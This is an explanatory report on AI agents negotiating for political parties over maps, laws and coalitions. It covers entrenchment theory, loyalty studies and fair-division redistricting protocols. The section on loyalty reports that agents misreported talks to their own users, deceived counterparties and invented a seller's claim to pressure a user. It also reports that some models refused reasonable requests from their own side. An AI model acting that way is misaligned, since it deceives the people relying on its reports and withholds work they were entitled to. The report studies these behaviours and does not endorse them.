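# Language-model agents as partisan negotiators in redistricting, legislatures and elections

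## What does it mean for a language model to negotiate for a political party?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a large body of earlier writing. Developers now connect these models to search engines, databases, email and other software, so that a model can work through a long task instead of answering a single question. Political parties take on long tasks when they bargain over electoral boundaries, the wording of laws and the terms on which they will govern together, and when they try to win over millions of voters every few years. A party can give any of this work to a language model and instruct it to act in the party's interest. This kind of partisanship is old, but it is harder to say what the party gains from the model's help and whether it can keep that gain after voters have changed their minds.

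Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI "agent". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To be included, a product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change something in the outside world through software tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. They added that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention, which applies equally to political agents. A definition that covers bargaining must be looser, because a negotiator may only exchange messages. Here, a language-model agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages. Its principal is the person or party it acts for.

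A language-model agent becomes a partisan agent when someone instructs or trains it to advance one party's interests. The usual way to instruct it is through the system prompt, which sets the model's role and goal before a task begins. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, recommends setting a role there and adds that even one sentence makes a difference. Political prompts can be much longer. In *Agentmandering*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models play both American parties. They told each agent to maximise its party's electoral advantage within the law, supplied different strategies for safe and contested states, and required the agent to justify every choice in terms of the party's long-term interest.

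Negotiating for a party does not give a model political convictions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a conversational model as playing characters, so it can play a committed partisan without holding a partisan's beliefs. A new prompt can make the same model negotiate for the other side. But the paper also says that the distinction between playing a part and acting in earnest starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects, for instance through email. A rival party has to answer a model's offer whether or not the model is only playing a part.

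### Advising, drafting and deciding

An agent's autonomy is a separate choice from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. On their account, a very capable agent with access to many tools still has little autonomy if it must ask before each step. They describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Other scales exist, and the labels conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one that calls the machine the "consultant" and another that uses the word for the human.

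In a negotiation what matters most is who commits the party, and for that purpose three degrees of delegation are enough.

An agent that advises leaves the talking and the choosing to a person. Paul Mitchell, the demographer who drew California's new congressional map in 2025, described work of roughly this kind to Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*. Mitchell drew the map, and AI helped to guide the process: a program could report that a draft had fewer Democratic districts than was possible, or that it split more cities than it had to. (Wang's article uses "AI" mainly for algorithms that generate and compare maps, which are a different technology from language models, but the division of labour is the same.)

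An agent can draft an offer, an amendment or a map for a person to read before it goes to the other side. An agent can also decide, which means it sends and accepts offers without asking anyone. Its principal sets the goal and limits beforehand and learns the result afterwards. The agents in the exercise by Li and colleagues made decisions this way, but only in simulation.

Of the degrees of delegation, drafting is the most likely to give the agent more control than intended. Approval is a meaningful check when the negotiator has time to read the draft and knows enough to object. With two hundred pages of amendments and a vote in the morning, the negotiator may only be signing off on a choice that the agent has in effect already made. Feng and colleagues consider their lowest level of autonomy, where the user stays in charge throughout, well suited to high-stakes expert work, partly because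 it is hard to say who is accountable when humans are barely involved. Most political bargaining seems to be work of this kind.

### Where parties could use such agents

Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral districts as populations shift. In the United States it normally follows the census, every ten years, and the districts must be connected and have nearly equal populations. Even under these rules, Texas can divide its more than 9,000 voting precincts among 38 congressional districts in trillions of ways. Several states have recently redrawn their maps without waiting for a census. Wang expects more to follow after the Supreme Court, in April 2026, sharply narrowed the section of the Voting Rights Act that protects minority voters from vote dilution. A partisan agent could bargain with a rival's agent over a shared map, or help a party that controls redistricting draw one alone.

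Gerrymandering is the drawing of districts to favour a party or group. The name dates from 1812, when critics compared a Massachusetts district approved by Governor Elbridge Gerry to a salamander. Mapmakers use two techniques. Packing concentrates the other party's voters in a few districts, which that party wins by far more votes than it needs. Cracking spreads its remaining voters too thinly to win the other districts. Suppose a state has thirty Blue voters and twenty Red, in five districts of ten voters each. A Red mapmaker packs eighteen Blue voters into two districts, nine in each, and cracks the other twelve across the remaining three, four in each. Red wins each of those three districts by six votes to four, and so holds three of the five seats with 40 percent of the vote.

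In legislatures, parties trade votes for wording, money and posts. Where no party has a majority, several may negotiate a coalition agreement, a written programme that also divides the ministries among them. The party or person who leads those talks and drafts the agreement is called the formateur. Language models are well suited to this work because much of it involves comparing drafts, working out what each partner would give up and in return for what, and finding language that everyone can sign. The stakes vary widely between clauses. A tax rate can change with the next budget, while a clause about who appoints judges may matter for decades.

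Elections involve negotiation only in a loose sense. A campaign's agent exchanges messages with many voters, none of whom can bind anyone else, and offers them reasons and promises in the hope of winning their votes. It might also write advertisements, answer questions or advise the campaign on where to spend its money. Chatbots that talk directly to voters have drawn the most research. The agent's immediate gain is only an election result, which voters can reverse next time.

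### The comparison with human advocates

People already take sides for a living in all three settings. Lawyers argue for the party that retains them, consultants write its messages, and mapmakers draw districts to order. Mitchell's brief in California was to find more Democratic seats in answer to Republican gerrymandering in Texas. Nobody expected him to be neutral, and the state's voters approved the result. Taking sides can also be defended on principle. *The Partisan Connection*, a law-review essay on the place of parties in democratic theory, argues that parties and partisanship are essential to democracy, and criticises setting popular democracy against party democracy. If that is right, an agent that helps a party put its case deserves no more suspicion than a speechwriter. It might also help small parties, which cannot afford the lawyers and analysts that large ones employ.

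Still, an agent differs from a human employee. A lawyer can refuse an instruction, give evidence about it later, and lose a licence for following it. With an agent, responsibility has to rest with the people who wrote the prompt and approved the output, if anyone can identify them. The other side may not know it is dealing with an AI, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose this by default to users or third parties. A party can also run a thousand copies of an agent on a task it would once have given to two consultants.

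Agents should be compared with real human processes, though, and those can be secretive even without language models. In late April 2026, Florida's legislature adopted a congressional map meant to give Republicans four additional seats, two days after receiving it from Governor Ron DeSantis. Wang reports that legislators of both parties had asked who took part in drawing the map, and that a senior official declined to give them a clearer account.

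### When an advantage becomes entrenchment

If taking sides is acceptable, the objection to a partisan agent must concern what it obtains. The kind of gain that ought to worry people is what legal scholars call entrenchment, a change that makes those who hold power harder to remove through later votes.

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) define entrenchment broadly, as making political change of any kind more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. A party that keeps winning because voters keep preferring it has not entrenched itself, and a law that lasts eighty years may simply be popular. Entrenchment implies that preferences have shifted and the political system has failed to respond. Detecting it requires a baseline of ordinary politics, and they describe two in common use. The first is what a present majority wants. Under the second, an arrangement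 is entrenched if it is harder to undo than it was to create. The two usually agree, but an unpopular incumbent whom nobody can dislodge is entrenched only by the first if she had to beat a predecessor with the same advantages to win office.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes make a related argument in *Politics as Markets* (1998), which compares politics to a market. Pildes later described this as a structural approach that values competition in the political system as a whole. In *Oversight of Regulated Political Markets*, Issacharoff (2000) restates the central claim that groups in power can make themselves immune from challenge, much as a monopolist keeps rivals out. The two scholars call this a "lockup". An entrenched minority is easy to judge because there is little to be said for it. Issacharoff finds it harder to judge a majority that holds power fairly and then rewrites the rules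 of future contests, because someone must decide where the normal privileges of winning end. He argues that lockups last because the institutions that could change the rules benefit from them.

Besides changing the rules, a party can change who applies them. Levinson and Sachs trace this tactic back to 1801, when a Federalist Congress that had just lost an election enlarged the federal courts and President John Adams filled new judgeships with loyal Federalists, appointed for life.

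These accounts together suggest that a gain entrenches a party if it changes the rules, or the people who apply them, so that the gain outlasts the majority that won it. This test works for a map, a coalition agreement or a campaign. A new bridge may outlast the government that built it, but it doesn't entrench that government because it leaves the rules unchanged. A new voting procedure changes the rules, but it entrenches nobody if the next majority can get elected under it and repeal it by an ordinary vote.

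Suppose a small party's agent, in coalition talks, secures a higher child benefit in exchange for support on the budget. This is legitimate advocacy, even though the other parties may regret the bargain, because a later majority can cut the benefit by the same kind of vote that raised it. Now suppose a governing party's agent searches thousands of lawful maps and finds one that would keep the party in control with 45 percent of the vote. If the legislature adopts that map, a majority of voters can turn against the party and fail to remove it, which is entrenchment even though every step was lawful. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a 2004 gerrymandering case, described a similar harm in plans that give most of the seats to a party with a minority of the votes. Redrawing the maps every ten years doesn't reliably fix this, because in states where the legislature draws the districts, the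 winners under one map draw the next.

Campaigning alone does not count as entrenchment under Levinson and Sachs's working definition, which takes voters' preferences as given, however they arose. An agent that persuades a million people to support its party has not entrenched that party. It may have lied to them, which is a serious wrong of a different kind, but a lasting hold on power becomes a danger only if the new majority changes the rules or the officials who enforce them.

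A positive answer is a reason to demand a justification, and sometimes a good one exists. Constitutions entrench rights on purpose, and independent central banks keep monetary policy out of the hands of whoever won the last election. The test also misses some attempts to keep a party in office. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining for public employees, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs read the law as an attempt to keep Republicans in office by weakening the Democrats' organisation, though it changed neither the election rules nor the officials who apply them. An agent could therefore help draft such a law without triggering the test. A test broad enough to catch it would also cover much of ordinary politics because, as they concede, nearly every political decision constrains later ones in some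 way. An outsider can at least check what the narrower test depends on, such as the text of a rule, the length of an appointment and the votes needed to reverse either.

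## How well does an agent serve the side it represents?

A partisan agent must be useful to its party before it can entrench anyone. It needs both loyalty, meaning that it keeps pursuing the party's aims when the other side argues, pleads or sets deadlines, and skill at getting good terms. An agent can have one without the other. Most of the research comes from commerce, where researchers can measure success in dollars, so applying it to political parties requires care.

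### Loyalty under pressure

Developers train chatbots to help whoever is talking to them, and in a negotiation that may be the opponent. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on scenarios in which an agent acts for one person while talking to another. In one example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who has a secret minimum price of $12,000. The agent can fail by revealing the figure, by giving in when the buyer threatens to walk away, or by hinting that the owner is in a hurry. It can also fail by refusing to summarize the owner's notes when she asks for them herself. A small party in coalition talks has similar secrets, such as the ministry it would settle for and the date by which it needs a deal, and it loses much of its leverage if its agent reveals either.

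Nine of the models failed in less than a fifth of the test cases. Three failed in more than half, nearly always because they refused reasonable requests from their own side. Li and Shi tried to improve matters with a system prompt of seven loyalty rules, and by training small models to imitate a larger one that had such a prompt. Both methods ran into the same trade-off: models that leaked less also refused more. They trace the habit of giving way to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to defer to the person in front of them. (Li works at Pine AI, whose agents dispute bills by phone, so the company has an interest in the problem.)

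Other experiments suggest that agents tend to favour agreement. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes models that disclose too much too early and prefer a deal even when it is bad for their principal. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models schedule meetings and buy products for a user. They completed nearly every task but often got the user a substantially worse result than they could have. Training can help, although *Loyal Agents* (2026) found that the leaks remaining after training occurred mostly in bargaining, when a model over-explained a legitimate point and revealed a limit or a deadline. A political party has more reason than a shopper to worry about an agent that favours agreement, because staying in opposition is often a respectable alternative to a bad deal.

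A party could keep a person involved throughout the negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, simulated by another model. The study covered 11,200 negotiations and eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, but in about 13 percent of runs they misreported the talks to that user. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. The misreporting rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

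This matters when an agent drafts offers and a person approves them, because that person usually relies on the agent's account of the talks. Pan and colleagues also tested a passive user, who answered every question with some version of "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings disappeared, but the agents still misled their users in some way in 8.6 percent of runs. A politician who approves whatever the agent proposes may therefore be misled without getting a better deal.

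### Do prompted partisans stay partisan?

The political experiments mostly measure whether a model playing a partisan keeps the partisan's views, which is slightly different from how well it serves that side. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write background stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated each problem's seriousness from 0 to 10 as the debate went on. A third agent, told only that it was an American, represented the model's default view.

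That third agent held its position, and the partisans moved towards it. When the default view favoured one side, the partisan from the other side moved the most. When it favoured neither, the two met somewhere in the middle. The partisans still drifted in the same direction after the researchers removed the third agent, and Republicans became more moderate even when they debated only each other. Most of these results came from GPT-3.5, and two small open models behaved similarly.

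Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the exercise with five other models and a separate model as judge. Over ten rounds, Republican agents generally moved towards the Democrats, who stayed close to where they had started. Neutral agents usually sided with the Democrats. Unlike in the earlier work, agents of the same party hardened each other's views on certain topics, as people often do. Whether agents drift towards the centre can therefore depend on the topic and on who else is in the conversation.

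Recent studies still find the default lean that seems to drive the drift. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and found all of them in one narrow centre-left region. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used multi-turn role-play, eight models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.34 on conservative ones.

However, a model that leans politically without instructions will not necessarily disobey them when it has them. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a series of ideological personas in the system prompt and collected 63,700 answers to a political questionnaire. The persona explained about 88 percent of the variation in answers on economics and 93 percent on social questions, while the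 choice of model explained less than 3 percent. The persona's share is large partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political range. Still, models that resisted their instructions would have shown up in the results, and hardly any did.

A system prompt can clearly set a current model's political position, but it is less certain how long that position lasts against an opponent. Bućan and colleagues asked for single answers with nobody arguing back, and the debate experiments used models that are now old. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a simulation of coalition talks, still treats personas made only by prompts as too fragile to keep their positions.

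An agent can also abandon its assigned role when the facts conflict with it. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) assigned models to read political statements charitably, looking for whatever was legitimate in them, and supplied a fact-check of each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed charitable in 39 percent of its texts and Mistral Large in 67 percent. (Mistral Large also classified the texts, which may have favoured it.) Claude stayed charitable every time it judged a statement to be largely plausible or better, but in none of the 71 attempts where it judged the statement to be selectively distorted, even under a prompt that told it to look for a valid core despite the fact-check. These roles are not parties, and the prompt gave facts some priority. But a party's agent will often have to defend a programme that includes a doubtful claim, and Dietrich's results suggest that the agent may then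 criticise instead of defend.

An agent that is willing to serve its party may still not know what the party wants. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models for the reasons behind 15 Romanian legislative proposals and compared the answers with the official explanations. The models did best on laws that implemented European Union directives, which follow a familiar template, and worst on unusual domestic proposals, such as one to earmark money for a particular religious institution. For those, they gave plausible reasons that had little basis. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local politics is a greater practical risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. An agent with this weakness could bargain hard for something its party does not care about.

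### Why unequal loyalty is a bias

Suppose that two parties use the same model to negotiate a spending figure. One wants $10 billion and the other $20 billion, and their agents normally split the difference, at $15 billion. If the first party's agent drifts to $14 billion during the talks while the other stays at $20 billion, they settle at $17 billion instead. The drift moves the settlement $2 billion further from what the first party wanted, even though both parties had equal access to the model and nobody told it to favour either of them. If the drift comes from the model's default view, the same party will lose in the next negotiation as well.

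A model that negotiates worse for one party than for another has a partisan effect, whatever the cause. If it served every party equally badly, it would be a nuisance but would not favor any of them. The difference in service is hard to detect in a single negotiation because every settlement involves concessions, and a party can't easily tell a sensible concession from an unnecessary one.

Some differences in service are fair. An agent that refuses to repeat falsehoods will be less useful to whichever party relies on them more, and most people would not want a developer to remove that difference. But models can be wrong about the facts, and much of politics concerns interests and values that fact-checking cannot settle. A farmers' party that wants higher subsidies is entitled to an agent that asks for them as firmly as another party's agent asks for cuts.

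There are several reasons to doubt that models' unreliability as partisans, including their drift towards the centre, will stop parties from using them to lock in power. The most practical is that a party can fine-tune a model instead of relying on a prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which changes its parameters and therefore its default views. *PoliTune* (2024) fine-tuned open models, which anyone can download and modify, towards chosen economic and political ideologies by training only a small fraction of their parameters.

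Any organised party can easily afford to fine-tune its own model. Taubenfeld and colleagues put 100 political questions to one of their own agents, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model on the 2,000 results in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Agents with unchanged background stories then drifted towards the model's new default views instead of the old ones. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) also fine-tuned models for particular ideologies on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for parties that use a commercial model without fine-tuning it.

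How well an agent serves its party also depends on the task. The debate experiments recorded attitudes, but an agent doesn't need attitudes to choose among district maps. It can count the seats its party would win under each map and pick the map with the most, even if it might sound moderate in a debate about guns. Where drift does weaken agents, it weakens some parties' agents more than others', which can give the less affected parties an advantage they did not have before.

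### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best-known test of whether a better model gets better terms, partly because the agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they might sell or buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. Their answers became the agents' system prompts, and each participant had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and no human could intervene.

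Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The participants honoured the results of one of the Opus-only markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Because many items sold in more than one market, Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences were statistically significant and large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller and $65 for the same bike when Opus did.

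Participants did not seem to notice a difference between the deals Opus and Haiku made for them. On a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price, after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

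This was a pilot among volunteers who work for the company that makes both models. Anthropic also points out that completed deals are not a random sample, so if Opus was better at finding promising trades, the figures may overstate its effect. But other experiments have also found that stronger models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over electronics, cars and houses, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three weaker ones as opponents. Weak sellers received about 9.5 percent less than a strong seller did from the same strong buyer, while weak buyers paid about 2 percent more than a strong one.

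Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a harder problem, in which a buyer and a seller must agree on both a quantity and a payment. The buyer knows more about demand than the seller does, and every round of delay has a cost. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table gives the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
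|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better whichever side it was on. When it was selling to a weaker model from the same family, it also held out longer before agreeing, which improved its result.

The ranking did not hold when models from different companies negotiated. Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model in the study, kept 27 percent of the profit when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 percent. Newer models do not always get a larger share of the gains either. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a business, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained 77 percent of the gains available in its negotiations, while its successor, Opus 4.8, obtained 67 percent but closed about three times as many deals.

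In Liang and Xu's study, how patient the instructions made an agent mattered more than which model it used. The instructions told each agent how much value it and the other side would lose with every further round. In the negotiations between the two GPT models, buyers took about 67 percent of the profit when they were the patient side and about 26 percent when the sellers were. Telling an agent that it will lose little by waiting changes what it should accept, whereas aggressive instructions, which failed in Anthropic's market, change its manner. A party leader who wants a better coalition deal would probably do well to spend less time on the agent's tone and more on deciding when to let the talks fail.

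Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, give a reason to doubt all of this. They had a buyer and a seller negotiate over a house, where both could accept any price between $225,000 and $235,000. Human negotiators typically settled at $230,000. The models tended to settle near one end of the range, even when the researchers changed which side had more leverage. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reached a median price of $225,000 both when the seller had many interested buyers and when the buyer had other houses to choose from. Shah and colleagues conclude that models ignore leverage and that more capable models do not negotiate better.

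The second conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment used four small OpenAI models, each of which played only against itself, so no model could beat a weaker one. Liang and Xu used larger, newer models and found that agents did respond to changes in patience, a form of leverage, though less than theory predicts. The result about leverage still deserves attention in politics, because a small party that could join either of two rival coalitions has a lot of bargaining power even with very few seats, and an agent that ignored this would fail to use the party's main advantage.

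### From prices to politics

Political bargains usually involve many issues, unlike the sale of a used bike, which has one issue and a clear winner. The best political bargains come from trades. If one party cares most about farm subsidies and another about railways, each can concede what it values less, and both will do better than if they split every item evenly. Pan and colleagues included two games of this kind, in which players divide several types of goods that they value differently. Involving a user brought no significant gain in either game. Pan and colleagues suggest that these games reward finding useful trades as well as pushing hard.

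Liang and Xu also found that, in their main experiment, the capability of the models had much more to do with the size of the joint profit than with how the two sides shared it. If that carries over to politics, better agents might help rival parties find compromises that tired human negotiators would miss. But a deal that is good for both parties can be bad for everyone else. For example, two parties may both welcome a map that makes all their sitting members safe. A bargaining experiment would count that map as a success for both sides, even though it would hurt voters who wanted a change.

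Parties also deal with each other repeatedly. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents with a user made misleading or improper statements to the other side in 5.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.6 percent for agents without one. This brought them no measurable benefit even in a single game. In a legislature it would probably harm the party they represent, because the other party will remember it when the next bill comes up. Another risk is that an opponent who can buy access to the same model could rehearse against it thousands of times and learn which kind of ultimatum tends to work.

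A deal between two agents in a market is final once they agree, but a coalition programme accepted by an agent binds nobody until the party's members or legislators approve it in a vote. A party with a weak agent can therefore reject the most lopsided bargains. The vote offers less protection against a small loss on each of a hundred clauses, or against one technical clause whose importance nobody has spotted. People in Anthropic's market saw the results and still rated the worse deals as just as fair as the better ones, so members or legislators may also miss such losses.

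Price experiments also have an agreed measure of winning, which most political negotiations lack. There is no formula for how many teachers a party should give up for a seat on a broadcasting council, so researchers cannot easily tell a good coalition deal from a bad one. Redistricting comes closest to a sale, because expected seats can measure the outcome as price does in a sale. The results on unequal models should therefore apply better to map-drawing than to most other political work. A later section describes experiments with mismatched models in redistricting, which test this more directly.

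### Who gets the better agent?

If better models win better terms, richer parties might gain an advantage by buying them. The evidence for this is fairly good when both models come from the same family and the sides bargain over a fixed sum. The problem would be most serious if the losing party never found out, because a party that believes its agent did well has no reason to replace it. The experience of Anthropic's employees also suggests that losing parties may not notice.

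Cheap agents could still help those who now have almost no support, such as a new party with four seats or a legislature whose members share a handful of researchers. Lucau and Voicu compared models' explanations of Romanian bills with the official ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.64 out of 5 for similarity, against 4.63 for GPT-5. The study was small, and its judge was another model that tended to give longer answers higher marks. Haiku was also less accurate on details. It gave wrong dates and invented article numbers within well-organised arguments, where a busy assistant without legal training would be unlikely to catch them.

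Understaffed parties face this problem in negotiation as well. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but who got better results when the AI negotiated for them. A party with few staff therefore has good reason to let an agent handle the whole negotiation, but it also has the fewest people to check whether the agent's reports are true. Careful briefing can provide some of the benefit of close involvement. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, users who briefed their agents properly at the start and then left them alone still gained 7 percent, about half of the 13.7 percent gain from close involvement. A small party can spend an hour briefing its agent even if it lacks the staff to watch the talks.

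The gap between large and small parties is likely to narrow in routine work such as reading bills and drafting amendments, where an adequate model is much better than none. It is likely to persist in hard bargaining. All parties can buy roughly the same models, so a large party's advantage there may come less from the model than from private polling, lawyers who can check a clause, and staff who can test a dozen sets of instructions before talks begin.

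Even if both parties had equally good agents, they would still have unequal numbers of votes. A minority with an excellent agent cannot stop a map that the majority has the votes to pass, unless the rules give the minority a step in the process that it controls.

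## What rules can make two rival parties draw a fair map?

Two children can share a cake without quarrelling if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, because the chooser will take the better one. Each child can be sure of getting what they consider at least half, even if neither is fair-minded and no parent judges the result. Researchers have looked for a similar protocol for redistricting, a fixed sequence of moves by which rival parties jointly produce a map. Each party would pursue its own interest, and the minority party would control some of the moves.

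Dividing a map into districts is harder than dividing a cake. The party with more voters in a district wins the whole seat, so a hundred extra supporters can win a seat in one district and make no difference in another. Two children can both be happy with their slices if one likes the icing and the other the fruit, but a party can gain a seat only if its rival loses one. The law also requires connected districts with equal populations, which limits where the lines can go.

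The most literal version of the cake rule gives each party part of the state. Landau, Reid and Yershov proposed that a neutral administrator offer several ways to split the state in two, with each party then drawing the districts on one side. Landau and Su defended the idea in *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) as a way to balance competing interests instead of looking for unbiased mapmakers. But someone still has to find an administrator whom both parties trust, and each side of the state ends up gerrymandered for the party that drew it. The fairness guarantee can also fail when districts must follow rules about their shape. De Silva and colleagues showed in *An analysis of a fair division protocol for drawing legislative districts* (2018) that each party's seat count is within two seats of the average of its best and worst possible results if there are no such rules, but can be arbitrarily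 far from that average if there are.

### One party cuts, the other freezes

Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, removed the neutral administrator. Their protocol, called I-cut-you-freeze, has the following steps:

1. The first party draws a complete map of the state.
2. The second party chooses one district on that map and freezes it, which makes it final. The other districts disappear.
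3. The second party draws new districts in the remaining territory, and the first party freezes one of those.
4. The parties keep swapping roles until every district is frozen.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its rival decides which of its drawings survive.

Suppose a state has six Red voters and nine Blue ones, and must divide them into three districts of five. Red has 40 percent of the vote, but if it drew the map alone, it could win two districts by putting three of its voters in each. Blue could instead win all three by drawing a map with two Red voters in every district.

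Under the protocol, Red might begin with its favourite map, which has three Red voters in the first district, three in the second and none in the third. If Blue freezes one of the Red districts, Red has a seat, but only three of the ten remaining voters are Red. Blue then splits those three between the last two districts and wins both. If Blue freezes the district without Red voters instead, six of the remaining ten are Red, and Blue packs five of them into one district and wins the other. Red ends up with one seat either way, and it also gets one if Blue draws first and both sides play well.

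Pegden and colleagues calculated the result for a large number of districts, assuming that both parties play perfectly and can ignore geography. A party with a share α of the voters wins this share of the seats:

- 2α² if α is at most one half
- 1 − 2(1 − α)² if α is more than one half

A party with 40 percent of the voters therefore wins 2 × 0.4² = 32 percent of the seats, and its rival wins 68 percent. The smaller party would win 80 percent if it drew the map alone and nothing if its rival did. The protocol is far from proportional for small parties, since a party with 20 percent of the voters would win only 8 percent of the seats. But it treats the two parties alike, and if people vote as the mapmakers expect, a party needs at least half of the voters to win more than half of the seats, for any number of districts.

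Drawing first is an advantage when there are few districts. In a state with ten, the exact version of the theorem gives a 40 percent party four seats if it draws first and three if it draws second. Pegden and colleagues expected no significant advantage in practice, but Mixon and Villar's *Utility Ghost* (2018) found a substantial one at realistic numbers of districts. Mixon and Villar proposed their own protocol, in which the parties take turns assigning single precincts to districts. Liang and Amenta's *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024) studied a simplified version in which a player must be able to show after every move that a lawful map is still possible. It proved that the minority can always get within one seat of its proportional share, which for a small party in a large state is much better than 2α².

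Pegden and colleagues also wanted to stop parties from packing a chosen group, such as a rival politician's most loyal supporters, into one district. Under I-cut-you-freeze, if the group is as large as one district's population, either party can make sure that no district contains more than 2/√n of it, where n is the number of districts. The limit is half of the group in a state with 16 districts and about a third in Texas, which has 38, but it gives no protection in a state with four or fewer.

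The party that wants to prevent packing spreads the group evenly across districts whenever it draws. When it freezes a district, it looks for one that contains few members of the group and whose removal will not leave the remaining members concentrated in a cut-off part of the state. Unlike the theorem about seats, this theorem holds even when districts must be connected, and Pegden and colleagues expect it to lose little in practice.

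The same guarantee can hurt a group that wants to stay together. An ethnic minority just large enough to fill one district might want a district where it can elect its own candidate. In a state with more than 16 districts, either party could use the protocol to prevent this. To protect such districts, the state would have to draw them before the parties took their first turn.

### One party draws the pieces, the other joins them

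A protocol with many rounds is hard to simulate on a real map, so politicians cannot easily find out what they would get from it. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca describe a shorter protocol, the Define-Combine Procedure, in *Supplementary Material for A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*. In a state with N seats, one party (the definer) draws 2N connected pieces with equal populations. The other party (the combiner) then joins neighbouring pieces in pairs to make the N districts.

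In theory this protects voters less well than I-cut-you-freeze. Suppose a party with 40 percent of the voters is the definer in a state with ten seats, and can again ignore geography. It draws 20 pieces so that its supporters make up exactly half of the voters in 16 of them and none in the other four. The combiner can pair the four empty pieces with four of the 16, and the definer loses those four districts. The combiner then has to pair the remaining 12 pieces with each other, which produces six tied districts. Palmer and colleagues count ties as wins for the definer, so it wins six seats. That is fewer than the eight it could win by drawing the map alone, but still a majority. If the party with 60 percent is the definer, it can win a majority in every piece and therefore every seat.

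Geography makes the definer's job harder, because small connected pieces limit the ways to combine voters from distant places. Palmer and colleagues used a computer search to estimate how many seats each party could win in the 44 states with more than one congressional seat, based on 2020 presidential votes. Democrats would win 137 of the 429 seats if Republicans drew every map alone, and 334 if Democrats did. With Define-Combine, Democrats would win 211 seats if Republicans were the definers everywhere and 249 if Democrats were. When the differences are added up state by state, the choice of who draws alone affects 197 seats, while the choice of definer affects 46.

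The table gives the number of seats Democrats would win in some of these states.

| State (seats) | Republicans draw alone | Republicans define | Democrats define | Democrats draw alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (38) | 8 | 19 | 17 | 28 |
| Pennsylvania (17) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| North Carolina (14) | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Virginia (11) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Massachusetts (9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wisconsin (8) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

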